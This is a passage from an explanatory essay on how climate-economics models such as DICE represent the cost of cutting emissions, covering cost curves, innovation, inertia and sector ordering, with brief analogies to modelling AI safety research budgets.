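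A constraint of this kind can even determine whether a target appears possible. The 1.5 °C limit is infeasible in DICE-2023. With the control rate capped, the main way left to cut emissions fast enough is to reduce output, which Barrage and Nordhaus estimate would have to fall by around 75 percent. When they removed the constraints on the control rate in a test run for the working paper, the model met the limit, but the carbon price had to rise from 6 dollars in 2020 to 400 dollars in 2040, and the total cost in today's terms was almost 1,000 trillion dollars.

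### Finding the line that produced the answer

In the stricter DICE-2023 scenarios, the recommendation to cut emissions by 24 percent by 2030 comes from the model's cap on emissions cuts, not from weighing costs against damages. Readers should therefore check which part of a model produced a recommendation before relying on it.

One warning sign is that very different assumptions give identical results, as with the three prices of 176 dollars. Another is a gap between the carbon price and the social cost of carbon. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the carbon price is 176 dollars in 2040, but the social cost of carbon is already 200 dollars in 2025 and still rising. Society would gain from removing more tons, so something other than the cost of removing them must be preventing it.

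Loosening the constraint and rerunning the model shows whether the constraint affects the recommendation. If it does, the constraint needs as much evidence as the cost curve. The same test applies to a model of AI safety spending that limits how fast the research budget or the number of researchers can grow. If that limit determines the recommended budget for the next five years, better estimates of how well research works will not change that budget.

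Limits on abatement in the distant future can also affect the optimal policy. The DICE-2016 code from GAMS allows a control rate of up to 120 percent after 2150, while DICE-2023 caps it at 110 percent. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* uses two versions of the abatement costs to represent uncertainty about removing more carbon dioxide than the economy emits. According to the paper, the timing and scale of such removal affect which control rates a planner should choose.

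Anyone who runs these tests should check what else changes with the chosen assumption. According to DICEModel.jl, DICE calibrates some parameters from others, so changing one by itself may not have the expected effect. The scenarios with different discount rates also differ in several other parameters and in their starting conditions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the discount rate.

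## How well the cost curves matched what happened

Climate economists choose the numbers in an abatement cost curve in two main ways. They fit a smooth curve to the results of larger models, or they list measures that would cut emissions and rank them by estimated cost. Projected costs for solar power have turned out to be far too high, but projections for eliminating the last remaining emissions are still mostly untested.

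### Fitting a curve to other models

Barrage and Nordhaus took the backstop price in DICE-2023 from the ENGAGE study. Bednar and Baklanov calibrated a simple model to each large model in that study, with a separate set of values for each. The simple model runs much faster than the large models, so a user can repeat a calculation with every set and see how much the results differ. Bednar and Baklanov regard this range as a robust representation of technological uncertainty.

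A close fit shows that the simple model reproduces the larger ones, but the larger ones may be wrong about costs. The range also depends on which results it includes. Bednar and Baklanov, for example, left out scenarios with non-standard discount rates and all results from two models whose data had gaps and inconsistencies. Above all, a range across models measures how much modellers disagree. If they all overestimate the cost of solar power, the true cost lies outside the range.

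### Ranking measures by cost

The consulting firm McKinsey produced the best-known ranking, a curve for 2030 that it published in 2009. To build such a curve, an analyst compares each measure with whatever it would replace:

abatement cost = (yearly cost of the measure − yearly cost of what it replaces) / tons avoided per year

The yearly cost includes fuel and a share of the purchase price. The analyst then draws each measure as a block whose height is its cost per ton and whose width is the tons it could avoid, and orders the blocks from cheapest to most expensive. The World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023) explains that this is appealing because someone with a fixed budget cuts emissions most by choosing the measures with the lowest costs.

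In a simple example, a house burns $600 worth of gas a year and emits 4 tons of carbon dioxide. Insulation costs $240 a year and halves gas use, which saves $300 and avoids 2 tons. The net saving is $60, so the abatement cost is −$30 a ton. A heat pump running on carbon-free electricity replaces all the gas and avoids all 4 tons. The equipment costs $500 a year and the electricity $400, which is $300 more than the gas, so the abatement cost is $75 a ton.

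A negative cost means that a measure would save money even if emissions did no harm. McKinsey found a large potential for such savings, but many economists doubted it, because owners would presumably have already installed insulation that paid for itself. The National Research Council's *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) records a workshop at which modellers argued over how many of these "free $20 bills" really existed.

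Hidden costs are one explanation. Mark Jaccard of Simon Fraser University told the workshop that the curves treat a new technology as a perfect substitute for the old one, with the same quality of service and the same risks. They leave out, for example, the disruption to a family that lives through a month of building work. Jayant Sathaye of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said that a curve that included all the barriers to these measures would show only about 45 percent of the savings.

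Sathaye showed that efficient equipment in the American steel industry can also have hidden benefits, such as less waste and maintenance, and that counting them can change both the costs and the ranking of measures. Some obstacles to efficiency are failures that policy could fix. Marilyn Brown of the Georgia Institute of Technology gave the example of electricity and gas companies whose profits depend on how much they sell, which discourages them from helping customers use less.

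Modellers have to decide how to treat measures with negative costs, because a model that searches for the best policy would adopt them at once, whatever the damage from climate change. Ackerman and Bueno (2011), in *Use of McKinsey abatement cost curves for climate economics modeling*, gave them all a cost just above zero. Even then, the remaining McKinsey data suggested that cutting emissions could be cheaper than many integrated assessment models had projected. According to Grubb and colleagues, DICE assumes that any profitable measures happen without policy, so its no-policy emissions already reflect them. If people do not adopt these measures, DICE leaves out some of the cheapest cuts.

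### When measures affect each other

The two measures for the house add up to 6 tons avoided, but the house emits only 4. Once the owner has insulated it, a heat pump can avoid only the remaining 2 tons. The heat pump's electricity bill falls to 200 dollars, but the equipment still costs 500 and replaces only 300 dollars' worth of gas. Each ton therefore costs 200 dollars to avoid instead of 75.

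*Marginal abatement cost curves* (Kesicki and Ekins, 2012) lists double counting and neglected interactions among the faults of curves that assess each measure separately. The ranking also puts insulation first, which can mislead an owner who wants to eliminate all the emissions. A heat pump alone costs 300 dollars a year more than the gas, and a heat pump with insulation costs 340 dollars more.

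Jaccard also objected that each block has a flat top, which implies that the last 20 percent of homes would cost the same to convert as the first 20 percent. He recommended drawing the curve from a model in which all the measures operate together and households and companies choose between them. This solves the problem of interactions but, like the first method, makes the curve depend on the larger model's assumptions about costs and behaviour.

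Glenk (2025), in *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves*, notes that some researchers have also estimated curves from how companies' emissions responded to different carbon prices. These estimates include hidden costs, because companies take those costs into account when they respond. The estimates are most reliable at carbon prices that companies have faced, so they are of little use for modelling the cost of cutting the last ton of emissions.

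Kesicki and Ekins also criticise the curves for leaving out changes over time. McKinsey's curve showed costs in a single future year, and a modeller who used it had to rely on a forecast for every technology on it.

### Solar, wind and batteries

Within about a decade of 2010, the average cost of solar electricity fell fivefold and that of onshore wind fell by about 30 percent. Grubb and colleagues compared the solar figure with projections that a wide range of institutions had made in 2011 and 2012, including one for the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Solar power already cost well below what those institutions had projected for 2030.

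*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compares 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models with the actual fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6 percent a year, and every projection was below 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in cost, 2010 to 2020 | Cost in 2020 as a share of cost in 2010 |
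|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54% |
| 15% (actual) | 20% |

Way and colleagues tested their methods on past data for more than 50 technologies, then made their own forecasts from the historical relationship between a technology's cost and the total amount produced. They found that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the fossil fuel system, even before counting climate damage. The DICE curve cannot show such a saving because its abatement cost is never below zero. Way and colleagues' forecasts assume that past trends continue, and they are weakest for technologies that have rarely been built.

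Costs have continued to fall. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, down from 41.7 cents in 2010. Onshore wind fell from 11.3 to 3.4 cents over the same period, and the cost of large battery systems fell by 93 percent.

These prices change where solar power sits on an engineering curve. Suppose that electricity from coal costs 6 cents and emits one kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Replacing it with solar power would have added 357 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide avoided at the 2010 cost, but saves 17 dollars per ton at the 2024 cost. This calculation leaves out the cost of supplying power at night, which matters more as the share of solar power rises, though cheaper batteries reduce it.

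Grubb and colleagues conclude that both engineering curves and models like DICE underestimated how far innovation could lower the cost of low-carbon electricity. Critics of engineering curves had mostly warned of the opposite error, that the curves made abatement look too cheap. Because missing hidden costs and missing innovation bias a curve in opposite directions, its total could be close to right even if it got both wrong.

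### DICE's projections for 2030

Grubb and colleagues compared what successive versions of DICE projected it would cost to cut 10 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2030. The projected cost fell by two thirds across versions, then rose again in DICE-2016. Grubb and colleagues call the rise a curious contrast to the evidence on renewable energy.

The table below extends this comparison to DICE-2023, using the published backstop prices and exponents. It gives the marginal cost in 2030, converted to 2019 dollars.

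| Version | 25% cut (dollars per ton) | 100% cut (dollars per ton) |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2013R | 33 | 400 |
| DICE-2016R | 65 | 600 |
| DICE-2023 | 68 | 630 |

The marginal cost of a 25 percent emissions cut in the DICE model roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2016 versions and did not fall in the 2023 version, while solar and wind power became much cheaper. DICE-2023 also covers methane and other gases, so a 25 percent cut in that version does not refer to quite the same emissions.

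Much of this is due to the form of the equation, in which a higher backstop price raises the marginal cost of every emissions cut by the same proportion. Barrage and Nordhaus took their backstop price from scenarios with zero net emissions. Their estimate of the cost of replacing a coal plant therefore depended on evidence about the emissions that are hardest to eliminate, even though there was much better evidence about coal plants.

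### The last tons

Cheap solar power does not show that the backstop price is too high, because solar power cannot eliminate all emissions. Most of the emissions that solar panels, wind turbines and batteries can eliminate come from electricity and transport, which produce more than half of the world's carbon dioxide. Emissions from steel, cement and chemicals are harder to eliminate. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from the fuel that heats it, so a cement works that switched to clean electricity would still have emissions to capture. Farmers would also have to deal with methane from cattle and nitrous oxide from fertiliser.

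Long flights need a fuel that is light for the energy it holds. Burning a ton of jet fuel emits about 3.16 tons of carbon dioxide. If jet fuel costs 800 dollars a ton and a clean substitute costs three times as much, avoiding those emissions costs an extra 1,600 dollars, or about 506 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. That is close to the DICE-2023 backstop price of 515 dollars in 2050. If the substitute eliminates only 80 percent of the emissions, the cost rises to about 630 dollars per ton.

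The alternative is to let some planes and farms continue to emit and remove the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air. *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions* (Rebonato, Kainth and colleagues, 2023) criticises DICE for implying that removal has the same marginal cost as abatement. The paper gives removal its own costs, based on the IPCC's 2022 report, and updates the model's damages and climate equations. Under the resulting optimal policy, yearly removal peaks at about the level of the world's current emissions. The paper describes present investment in removal as marginal at best, so its policy relies on cost estimates for an industry that barely exists.

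Carbon removal could also cap the cost curve, because nobody needs to pay more to prevent a ton of emissions than to take a ton out of the air. If removal cost 300 dollars a ton in 2050 and its supply were unlimited, the DICE-2023 curve would rise to 300 dollars at a cut of 71 percent and stay flat from there. The backstop price would fall by 42 percent, but the total cost of reaching net zero emissions would fall by only about 15 percent, because the first 71 percent of cuts would cost the same as before. Supply is limited, however, and Bednar and Baklanov cap both the amount of carbon capture and its growth in each period.

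### Wrong in the first half, right at the end

Suppose that in 2050 the cheaper half of abatement costs nothing, because clean electricity and electric cars are as cheap as the technologies they replace. Suppose also that DICE-2023 is exactly right about the more expensive half, including the $515 cost of the last ton. The table compares the cuts that different carbon prices would produce. The middle three prices are those of the Paris, optimal and 2 °C policies.

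| Carbon price in 2050 (dollars per ton) | Cut on the DICE-2023 curve | Cut if the first half is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 63 | 27% | 50% |
| 115 | 39% | 50% |
| 200 | 55% | 55% |
| 515 | 100% | 100% |

At a carbon price of 115 dollars, a government relying on DICE would expect to cut emissions by 39 percent but would cut them by 50 percent. At 200 dollars, it would get exactly the cut it expected. DICE overstates the cost of moderate cuts much more than the cost of strict ones. A 55 percent cut would cost less than a quarter of what DICE projects, while a complete cut would cost about a sixth less than projected.

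A modeller could try to correct the first half of the curve by raising the exponent. Raising it to 6 lowers the marginal cost of a 50 percent cut from 170 to 16 dollars and leaves the cost of the last ton at 515. But it also lowers the marginal cost of a 75 percent cut from 325 to 122 dollars, although nothing in this example has made those tons cheaper. With only two numbers to adjust, the modeller cannot correct one part of the curve without changing another. Splitting the curve into two pieces, one for electricity and cars and one for everything else, would avoid this, but each piece would need its own evidence.

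### Errors that models share

Barrage and Nordhaus used the median across models for their backstop price. A median reduces errors that differ from model to model, but not errors that all the models share. The median of the 2,905 solar cost projections would have been badly wrong, and so would the most optimistic projection.

Models can share an error when modellers leave out the same thing. Grubb and colleagues report that most models in the IPCC's assessments ran without induced innovation, the technical progress that comes from policy, prices or deployment. Many of these models could include it, but doing so makes them much harder to run and more sensitive to their assumptions. A simple curve fitted to the results leaves it out too, however well the curve fits. Forecasts of AI risk may have a similar weakness if forecasters rely on the same few arguments.

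A cost formula gives equally precise figures whether or not there is evidence to check them against. DICE-2023 gives 6 dollars a ton for a 5 percent cut in emissions in 2020, which modellers can compare with carbon prices that companies have paid. They cannot check its figure of 586 dollars for a 90 percent cut this way, because the world has never come close to such a cut.

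## Letting today's effort change tomorrow's costs

In DICE, the cost of cutting emissions does not depend on past cuts. Grubb and colleagues call this assumption temporal independence, and they argue that it matters as much for policy as the long dispute over climate damages.

Sudden cuts have arisen in DICE, although its defenders can point to its smooth optimal path. In an earlier working paper, Grubb and colleagues attribute this smoothness to the assumption of a single planner with perfect foresight, not to any extra cost of cutting emissions quickly. When damages were ten times as high in DICE-2016, emissions fell by a factor of four in the first time step and soon reached zero. DICE-2023 caps the control rate, which rules out such a jump, but the cap does not make later cuts depend on earlier ones.

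Past effort can affect present costs. Policy can cause innovation, which lowers the price of clean technology. Power stations, buildings and railways last for decades, so replacing them quickly costs more than replacing them slowly. Economists call this inertia. Early choices can also make an energy system hard to leave, which economists call path dependence.

### Research and deployment

Higher energy prices lead to more invention. According to the reviews that Grubb and colleagues cite, a 10 percent rise in energy prices increases energy patents by 3 to 6 percent. Technology also gets cheaper as companies build more of it, which economists call learning by doing. Research and deployment both lower future costs, but they have different effects on how much to abate now.

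Goulder and Mathai (2000) showed in *Optimal CO2 abatement in the presence of induced technological change* that progress through research justifies postponing some abatement, while learning by doing has an ambiguous effect on timing. To see why, suppose an economy emits 100 tons in each of two periods. In each period, the first ton costs 1 dollar to remove, the second costs 2 dollars, and so on. There is no discounting. In one case, the planner must remove 100 tons in total. In the other, the planner chooses the total, and each ton emitted does 50 dollars of harm.

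| Technical progress | Tons removed if the total must be 100 | Tons removed if each ton does 50 dollars of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, then 50 | 50, then 50 |
| Research halves all costs in the second period | 33, then 67 | 50, then 100 |
| Each ton removed in the first period lowers all second-period costs by 0.5% | 47, then 53 | 63, then 73 |

When research halves later costs and total abatement is fixed, the planner delays abatement, though the research has to start early. If instead each ton emitted does 50 dollars of harm, the planner has no reason to wait in this example. In a full climate model, however, cheaper cuts later would reduce future warming, and therefore the harm done by a ton emitted today. That would justify somewhat less abatement now.

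Learning by doing makes later emissions cuts cheaper, which is a reason to wait, but only if earlier cuts are made, which is a reason to start sooner. If the total amount to be cut is fixed, the reason to wait is slightly stronger. If instead each ton emitted does 50 dollars of harm, the planner removes 63 tons in the first period, compared with 50 without learning. The last ton costs 63 dollars to remove and prevents only 50 dollars of harm, but removing it also saves 13 dollars on the cuts in the second period.

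A company that removes this ton may not receive the 13 dollars in later savings, since its competitors can copy what it learned. A carbon tax of 50 dollars would then produce too little abatement, and the government would have to add a subsidy of 13 dollars. The rule from the soot example, to stop when marginal cost equals the harm prevented, now holds only if we add these later savings to the harm prevented.

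Goulder and Mathai found in simulations that induced innovation had very little effect on the timing of abatement but could have a large effect on the total amount over time, especially with learning by doing. They also proved that induced innovation lowers the optimal carbon tax if the climate target is fixed, or if there is no fixed target but each addition to the carbon dioxide in the air does more harm than the one before.

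The effect of learning also depends on its mathematical form. In the table, learning lowers every cost by the same percentage, so it saves the most money on the most expensive tons. Seshadri found that this form, which is common in climate models, delays abatement under a fixed limit on emissions. If learning instead lowers the cost of every ton by the same dollar amount, Seshadri's equations imply earlier abatement whenever the interest rate is positive. A modeller choosing the form of the learning term can therefore change the timing of abatement without meaning to.

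In *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (2024, updated March 2025), Coppens, Dietz and Venmans compared a model in which research lowers abatement costs with one in which costs fall along the same path by themselves. They proved that the optimal carbon tax and emissions are the same in both, as long as research costs little relative to the whole economy. This partly defends DICE, whose falling backstop price could represent the results of well-funded research. This defence fails if nobody funds the research, because costs in DICE fall anyway.

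### Why research added little in R&DICE and ENTICE

Nordhaus built a version of DICE with induced innovation, called R&DICE. In *Modeling Induced Innovation in Climate-Change Policy*, he explained that economists had mostly avoided the subject because they had little firm evidence about what drives technical change and found it hard to model. R&DICE replaces the usual abatement with research that lowers the carbon needed per unit of output. Companies in R&DICE cannot replace fuel with capital or labour, which ordinary DICE allows, so comparing the two models separates the effect of research from that of substitution. Emissions fell more slowly in R&DICE, and Nordhaus concluded that induced innovation was less important than substitution.

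*ENTICE* (Popp 2003) allowed both at once and, unlike earlier models, used data on energy patents to set how strongly research responds. An optimal carbon tax was worth 1.74 trillion dollars if energy research stayed at its no-policy level, and 1.88 trillion if research responded to the tax. Induced innovation raised the gain from climate policy by 8.3 percent but lowered warming after a century by only 0.04 percent. Nearly all the extra gain came from making the same emissions cuts more cheaply.

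The gain was small partly because the tax was small. In 2005 the tax was about 10 dollars per ton of carbon (less than 3 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide) and made up 3.5 percent of the price of carbon fuels. In Popp's calibration, a 1 percent rise in energy prices increases energy research by 0.35 percent, so the tax increased research by a little over 1 percent. Spending on energy research was about 10 billion dollars a year in the model's first period, so the tax added a little over 100 million dollars a year. A tax equal to the social cost of carbon in DICE-2023 would be many times higher and would lead to more research.

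Diminishing returns also kept the gain down. In ENTICE, research spending R and the existing stock of energy knowledge H produce new knowledge according to

new knowledge = a × R^b × H^φ

where a sets the scale, and b and φ are both between 0 and 1. If b were 0.5, doubling the research budget would produce only 41 percent more new knowledge in that period. Because φ is below 1, the same budget also adds a smaller percentage to a large stock than to a small one. Popp had found this pattern in the data. Energy patenting began to fall in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked, and he attributed the fall to inventors running out of good ideas.

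The most important limit was crowding out, the loss of other research when scientists move into energy. Popp assumed that each additional dollar of energy research displaces 50 cents of other research. Because studies find that research benefits society about four times as much as ordinary investment, he subtracted four dollars of investment for every dollar of other research lost.

| Share of new energy research that displaces other research | Increase in the gain from climate policy, if energy research adjusts | Increase, if energy research stays at its original level |
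|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 9.5% |
| Half | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| All | 1.8% | 7.6% |

The middle column varies widely because the planner does much more research when it is cheap. R&DICE has a fixed research budget for the whole economy, so it corresponds to the last row. Popp considered partial crowding out more realistic, but the evidence for a rate of one half is weak. In his regression on American data from 1972 to 1998, each dollar of energy research displaced an estimated 41 cents of other research, but the standard error was $1.09, so the data are compatible with both no crowding out and complete crowding out.

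A model of AI safety spending also needs an assumption about what new safety researchers would otherwise have done. If they would have done other valuable work, their salaries understate what society gives up.

ENTICE also left out clean alternatives to fossil fuels, because research in the model only reduced the amount of fuel needed. When Popp later added a backstop technology, its availability raised welfare more than induced innovation did.

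### How clean technology can take over

In R&DICE and ENTICE, fossil fuels remain the cheapest choice whenever governments ignore the climate. Acemoglu and colleagues (2012), in *The environment and directed technical change*, dropped that assumption. Their model has a clean sector and a dirty one, which produce close substitutes, and a fixed number of scientists who can work in either. As Coppens and colleagues write it in continuous time, clean technology improves according to

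yearly increase in A = ξ × z × A

where A is the productivity of the clean sector, z is the number of scientists working on it, and ξ is how productive each scientist is. A given number of scientists adds the same percentage every year, however advanced the technology already is.

Dirty technology starts ahead, and companies earn more by improving the technology that already dominates the market, so scientists work on fossil fuels and the gap widens. A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, and the subsidy moves every scientist into the clean sector, where they raise its productivity by 2 percent a year. The clean sector catches up after 35 years. Soon afterwards companies prefer clean research even without the subsidy, so the government can end it. The optimal carbon tax could be very low in this model because the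 temporary subsidy is so effective.

Crowding out does little harm here because the scientists come from fossil fuel research, which loses most of its value once the economy stops using fossil fuels. In ENTICE, they come partly from research that makes the whole economy more productive.

The result depends on research never getting harder, but data on technology costs suggest that it does. Coppens and colleagues estimated from climate model scenarios that abatement costs fall by about 14 percent each time cumulative abatement doubles. At that rate, halving the cost takes about a 27-fold increase in cumulative abatement, and halving it again takes another 27-fold increase. They point out that the equation used by Acemoglu and colleagues cannot produce this slowdown. Other models of the same type can, for example by giving energy productivity a physical maximum.

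Grubb and colleagues summarise a critique by Pottier and colleagues, who called the model's representation of the economy "incorporeal". In the model, clean energy displaces fossil fuels quickly and easily once it becomes cheap enough, as if there were no power stations to replace. Grubb and colleagues conclude that a realistic model has to combine learning with inertia.

### A test of learning by doing

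Coppens and colleagues built such a model with a simple climate, a marginal abatement cost that rises linearly, and an extra cost for abating quickly. They set its cost parameters using 739 scenarios from 13 families of larger models, then solved it three times: with no technical progress, with progress that comes with time alone, and with progress that comes from abatement.

| | No progress | Progress with time | Learning by doing |
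|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost in 2020 (dollars per ton) | 191 | 140 | 213 |
| Marginal cost in 2050 (dollars per ton) | 421 | 285 | 346 |
| Emissions in 2030 (billion tons) | 39 | 41 | 30 |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tons) | 35 | 7 | 18 |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.0 °C | 2.5 °C | 2.4 °C |

Technological progress that comes with time lowers the optimal marginal cost in 2020 by 26 percent, while learning by doing raises it by 12 percent, to 213 dollars. Of that, 143 dollars is climate harm avoided and 70 dollars is savings on later abatement. A government could cover the first part with a carbon tax and the second with a subsidy for clean technology. Both kinds of progress lead to almost the same warming in 2100, so the choice between them mainly affects how soon to act.

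Learning does not always justify more early effort. When Coppens and colleagues limited warming to below 1.75 °C in their model, learning made the marginal cost in 2020 33 percent lower than it was with no progress, and early emissions were higher. Such a limit requires very large cuts anyway, so learning mainly makes them cheaper. Learning also lowered the initial marginal cost when the discount rate was low.

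To isolate the benefit of acting early, they compared the learning model with a copy in which costs followed the same path but the planner ignored the effect of abatement on later costs. Accounting for that effect raised the initial marginal cost by 41 percent and lowered warming in 2100 by 0.13 °C. They call these figures an upper bound, because only part of real progress comes from deployment.

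Most large climate models leave out the benefit of lowering later costs by acting today. Coppens and colleagues examined 22 model families. In 13, technology improves with time alone. In another five, deployment lowers later costs, but this benefit is not counted when the best policy is calculated. Only four include the full effect.

### Whether deployment causes the fall in costs

All these results assume that building more of a technology makes it cheaper. The evidence comes largely from learning curves, which plot a technology's cost against the total amount produced. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2014) warned of major problems with using such curves in climate models, including that cost and production can be correlated without one causing the other.

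Suppose the cost of a device falls by 5 percent a year because of progress in unrelated industries, while the total number ever made doubles every five years. Its cost then falls by 23 percent with each doubling. An economist who plotted cost against total production would see rapid learning, although production contributed nothing, and a government that subsidised production would get more devices but would not make the cost fall any faster. Falling costs can also cause production to rise, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

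Grubb and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is not causation, but they consider the evidence that deployment affects costs unequivocal. They point out that with deployment, companies build larger factories, suppliers specialise, workers and users gain experience, and banks lend more cheaply once a technology has a track record. The cost of solar power also varies between countries with the size and maturity of the local industry, as well as with the amount of sunshine. Germany's renewable energy programme cost more than a hundred billion dollars, and they regard much of that as an investment that made solar power cheap for everyone.

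These mechanisms make learning rates of zero unlikely, but they do not establish what rate a model should use. Some of the savings could also be temporary. Engineers may remember a better design after production falls, but a half-empty factory loses its economies of scale. A model in which costs depend on all past production treats both kinds of savings as permanent.

The scenarios that Coppens and colleagues used can't show whether costs fall with time or with cumulative abatement, because the two rise together and both explanations fit about equally well. The scenarios are also the output of models, so the estimates measure what modellers assumed about progress. The comparison therefore shows how much depends on the source of progress, but not which source is the main one. This kind of uncertainty is partly why Barrage and Nordhaus left induced innovation out of DICE-2023.

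### A cost for speed

Inertia is easier to observe than learning. Coal plants typically last about 40 years. In the countries that led its adoption, nuclear power took about 20 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual size. Developed economies took 25 to 33 years to adjust to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Grubb and colleagues conclude that major energy transitions take 20 to 40 years. Some changes have been faster, such as the fall in British coal power from 35 percent of electricity in 2013 to under 5 percent five years later.

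Grubb and colleagues added inertia to DICE by splitting the cost of abatement into a part that depends on its level and a part that depends on its speed:

C = c × [(1 − p) × μ^θ + p × (T^θ / (θ + 1)) × v^θ]

Here C is the cost as a share of output, μ is the control rate, v is how much the control rate rises in a year, and T is the normal length of a transition in years. The exponent θ is the one in the DICE cost curve, and c sets the overall scale. The share p, called pliability, is between 0 and 1. At p = 0, only the level of abatement matters and the equation is the one in DICE. At p = 1, the world pays only for changes in the level of abatement, so keeping emissions at zero costs nothing once they reach zero. The resulting model is called DICE-PACE, for "Pliable Abatement Cost Elements".

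The fraction in the second term makes the two kinds of cost comparable by giving them equal totals if the control rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over T years. The table shows this for a 30-year transition with an exponent of 2.6 and a constant c. Costs are percentages of c, the yearly cost of a complete cut in DICE.

| Year | Control rate | Cost at p = 0 | Cost at p = 0.5 | Cost at p = 1 |
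|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 6% | 17% | 28% |
| 20 | 67% | 35% | 31% | 28% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 28% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

With no pliability, the cost starts low, rises steeply and continues for as long as emissions stay at zero. With full pliability, the cost stays level for 30 years and then ends. But completing the transition in 15 years instead of 30 multiplies the yearly cost by six and the total by three.

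In DICE-PACE with a transition time of 30 years, initial spending on abatement is 0.055 percent of GDP at p = 0 and about 0.3 percent at p = 1. Warming stays below 2.3 °C at p = 1, even with the modest damages in DICE-2016. With damages three times as high, initial spending is 1 percent of GDP and warming stays below 2 °C. Spending declines after a few decades, whereas in DICE it grows for more than a century.

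In such a model, early action reduces emissions at once and leaves less of the transition to pay for later. Suppose replacing a coal plant costs 1,000 dollars for each ton it emits per year, and the clean plant costs no more to run and lasts indefinitely. Replacing it in 2030 instead of 2040 avoids ten years of emissions, or ten tons for each 1,000 dollars. The owner would have spent the 1,000 dollars in 2040 anyway, so the only extra cost is ten years of interest. At 4 percent a year, that interest is worth 324 dollars in 2030, or 32 dollars for each ton avoided. Under temporal independence, the world would pay the full cost of abatement in each of those ten years and save nothing afterwards.

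### How pliable the energy system is

Nobody has measured the pliability, p. Grubb and colleagues suggest that it lies between 0.5 and 1, but they present this as a claim that needs further research. The evidence they review shows that learning and inertia exist, which rules out a pliability of zero, but it does not show what share of abatement costs would disappear after a transition.

That share probably differs between sectors. It seems high for solar power and electric cars, which can become as cheap as what they replace, and low for capturing carbon dioxide from a cement works, because the equipment needs energy every year. Clean jet fuel, if it stays more expensive than ordinary fuel, also adds to an airline's costs on every flight. A pliability of 1 for the whole economy would mean that even these costs eventually disappear. The most expensive tons to abate, which determine the backstop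 price, may therefore be the least pliable.

Pliability also combines inertia, which makes fast change expensive, with learning, which makes clean technology cheaper to use. Modellers may want to keep these effects separate. An economy could have strong inertia but little learning, for instance if replacing its equipment took decades and the new equipment still cost more to run. DICE-PACE cannot represent that case properly, because a single number determines both how much speed costs and how much of the cost is temporary. The first version of the equation, which Grubb used in the 1990s, had separate coefficients for level and speed.

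The size of the effect is uncertain, as comparing DICE-PACE with Coppens and colleagues' model suggests. On a straight-line marginal cost curve, the 41 percent increase in initial marginal cost in Coppens and colleagues' model would roughly double initial spending, ignoring the cost of speed. In DICE-PACE, going from p = 0 to p = 1 increases initial spending more than fivefold. The models also differ in their damages and discounting, but both imply that, when no temperature limit applies, ignoring the effect of today's abatement on later costs leads to too little abatement today.

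IMACLIM-R, a more detailed model that includes the slow change of cities and transport systems, finds larger losses in the early years. In a comparison that Grubb and colleagues describe, ambitious climate policy lowered consumption by about 5 percent in the first few decades, before consumption recovered and carbon prices fell. The spending profile resembles the one in DICE-PACE, but the initial sacrifice is much larger than 0.3 percent of GDP. Strong inertia is a reason to start early, but it also makes a rapid start expensive.

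Path dependence is even harder to model. Energy use per person differs by a factor of almost three among rich countries with similar incomes. Emissions per person in Europe and Japan have been less than half those in North America for decades, with no sign of convergence. Grubb and colleagues argue that institutions, infrastructure and industries with an interest in fossil fuels keep each country on its own path. But lasting differences in policy, such as fuel taxes, could produce the same gap, so the gap alone does not show that an early push would permanently change a country's path. Few if any global models include path dependence beyond the effects of equipment and learning.

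### Which cuts to make first

Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) found in *When Starting with the Most Expensive Option Makes Sense* that it can be a mistake to start with the cheapest measures in a cost ranking when abatement requires investment in long-lived equipment. For example, it can be better to spend 25 dollars to avoid a ton of emissions in a sector with a lot of equipment to replace, such as electricity, than 15 dollars in a sector with less to replace.

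The reason is that large sectors take longer to convert. Suppose one sector emits 10 billion tons a year and another emits 6 billion, and both have to reach zero in 20 years. In each, the marginal cost of converting equipment rises in proportion to the pace, reaching 50 dollars per ton of yearly emissions at a pace of 1 billion tons a year. Ignoring discounting and climate damage, the cheapest plan is to spread each sector's conversion evenly over the 20 years. The large sector then converts 0.5 billion tons a year at a marginal cost of 25 dollars, and the small one converts 0.3 billion at 15 dollars, for a total cost of 170 billion dollars.

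A planner who always chose the cheapest ton available would keep the two marginal costs equal. Each sector would convert 0.4 billion tons a year at a marginal cost of 20 dollars a ton. The small sector would finish after 15 years, but the large one would still have 4 billion tons to convert in the last five years. It would have to double its pace, which would raise its marginal cost to 40 dollars a ton. The total cost would be 200 billion dollars, about 18 percent more than if each sector had kept to its own pace.

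This argument does not depend on learning. In a VoxEU article, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues say that starting with the hardest sectors makes sense even when no technical change is expected. Learning can be a separate reason to start there, because early investment in an expensive technology such as offshore wind may make it competitive later. DICE cannot represent either reason, because its single cost curve always takes the cheapest cuts first and has no separate sectors that could run out of time.

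The case for starting with expensive cuts is strongest when the target is firm and conversion is slow. If people can adopt a measure within a year, such as switching to more efficient light bulbs, delaying it saves no time elsewhere and allows more emissions. One carbon price can still cover every sector, because the owner of a power station that will run for 40 years has to consider the price in all of those years. A low price today can therefore justify an expensive investment, but only if companies believe that future governments will keep raising it.

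## Rewriting AI risk reduction as a cost curve

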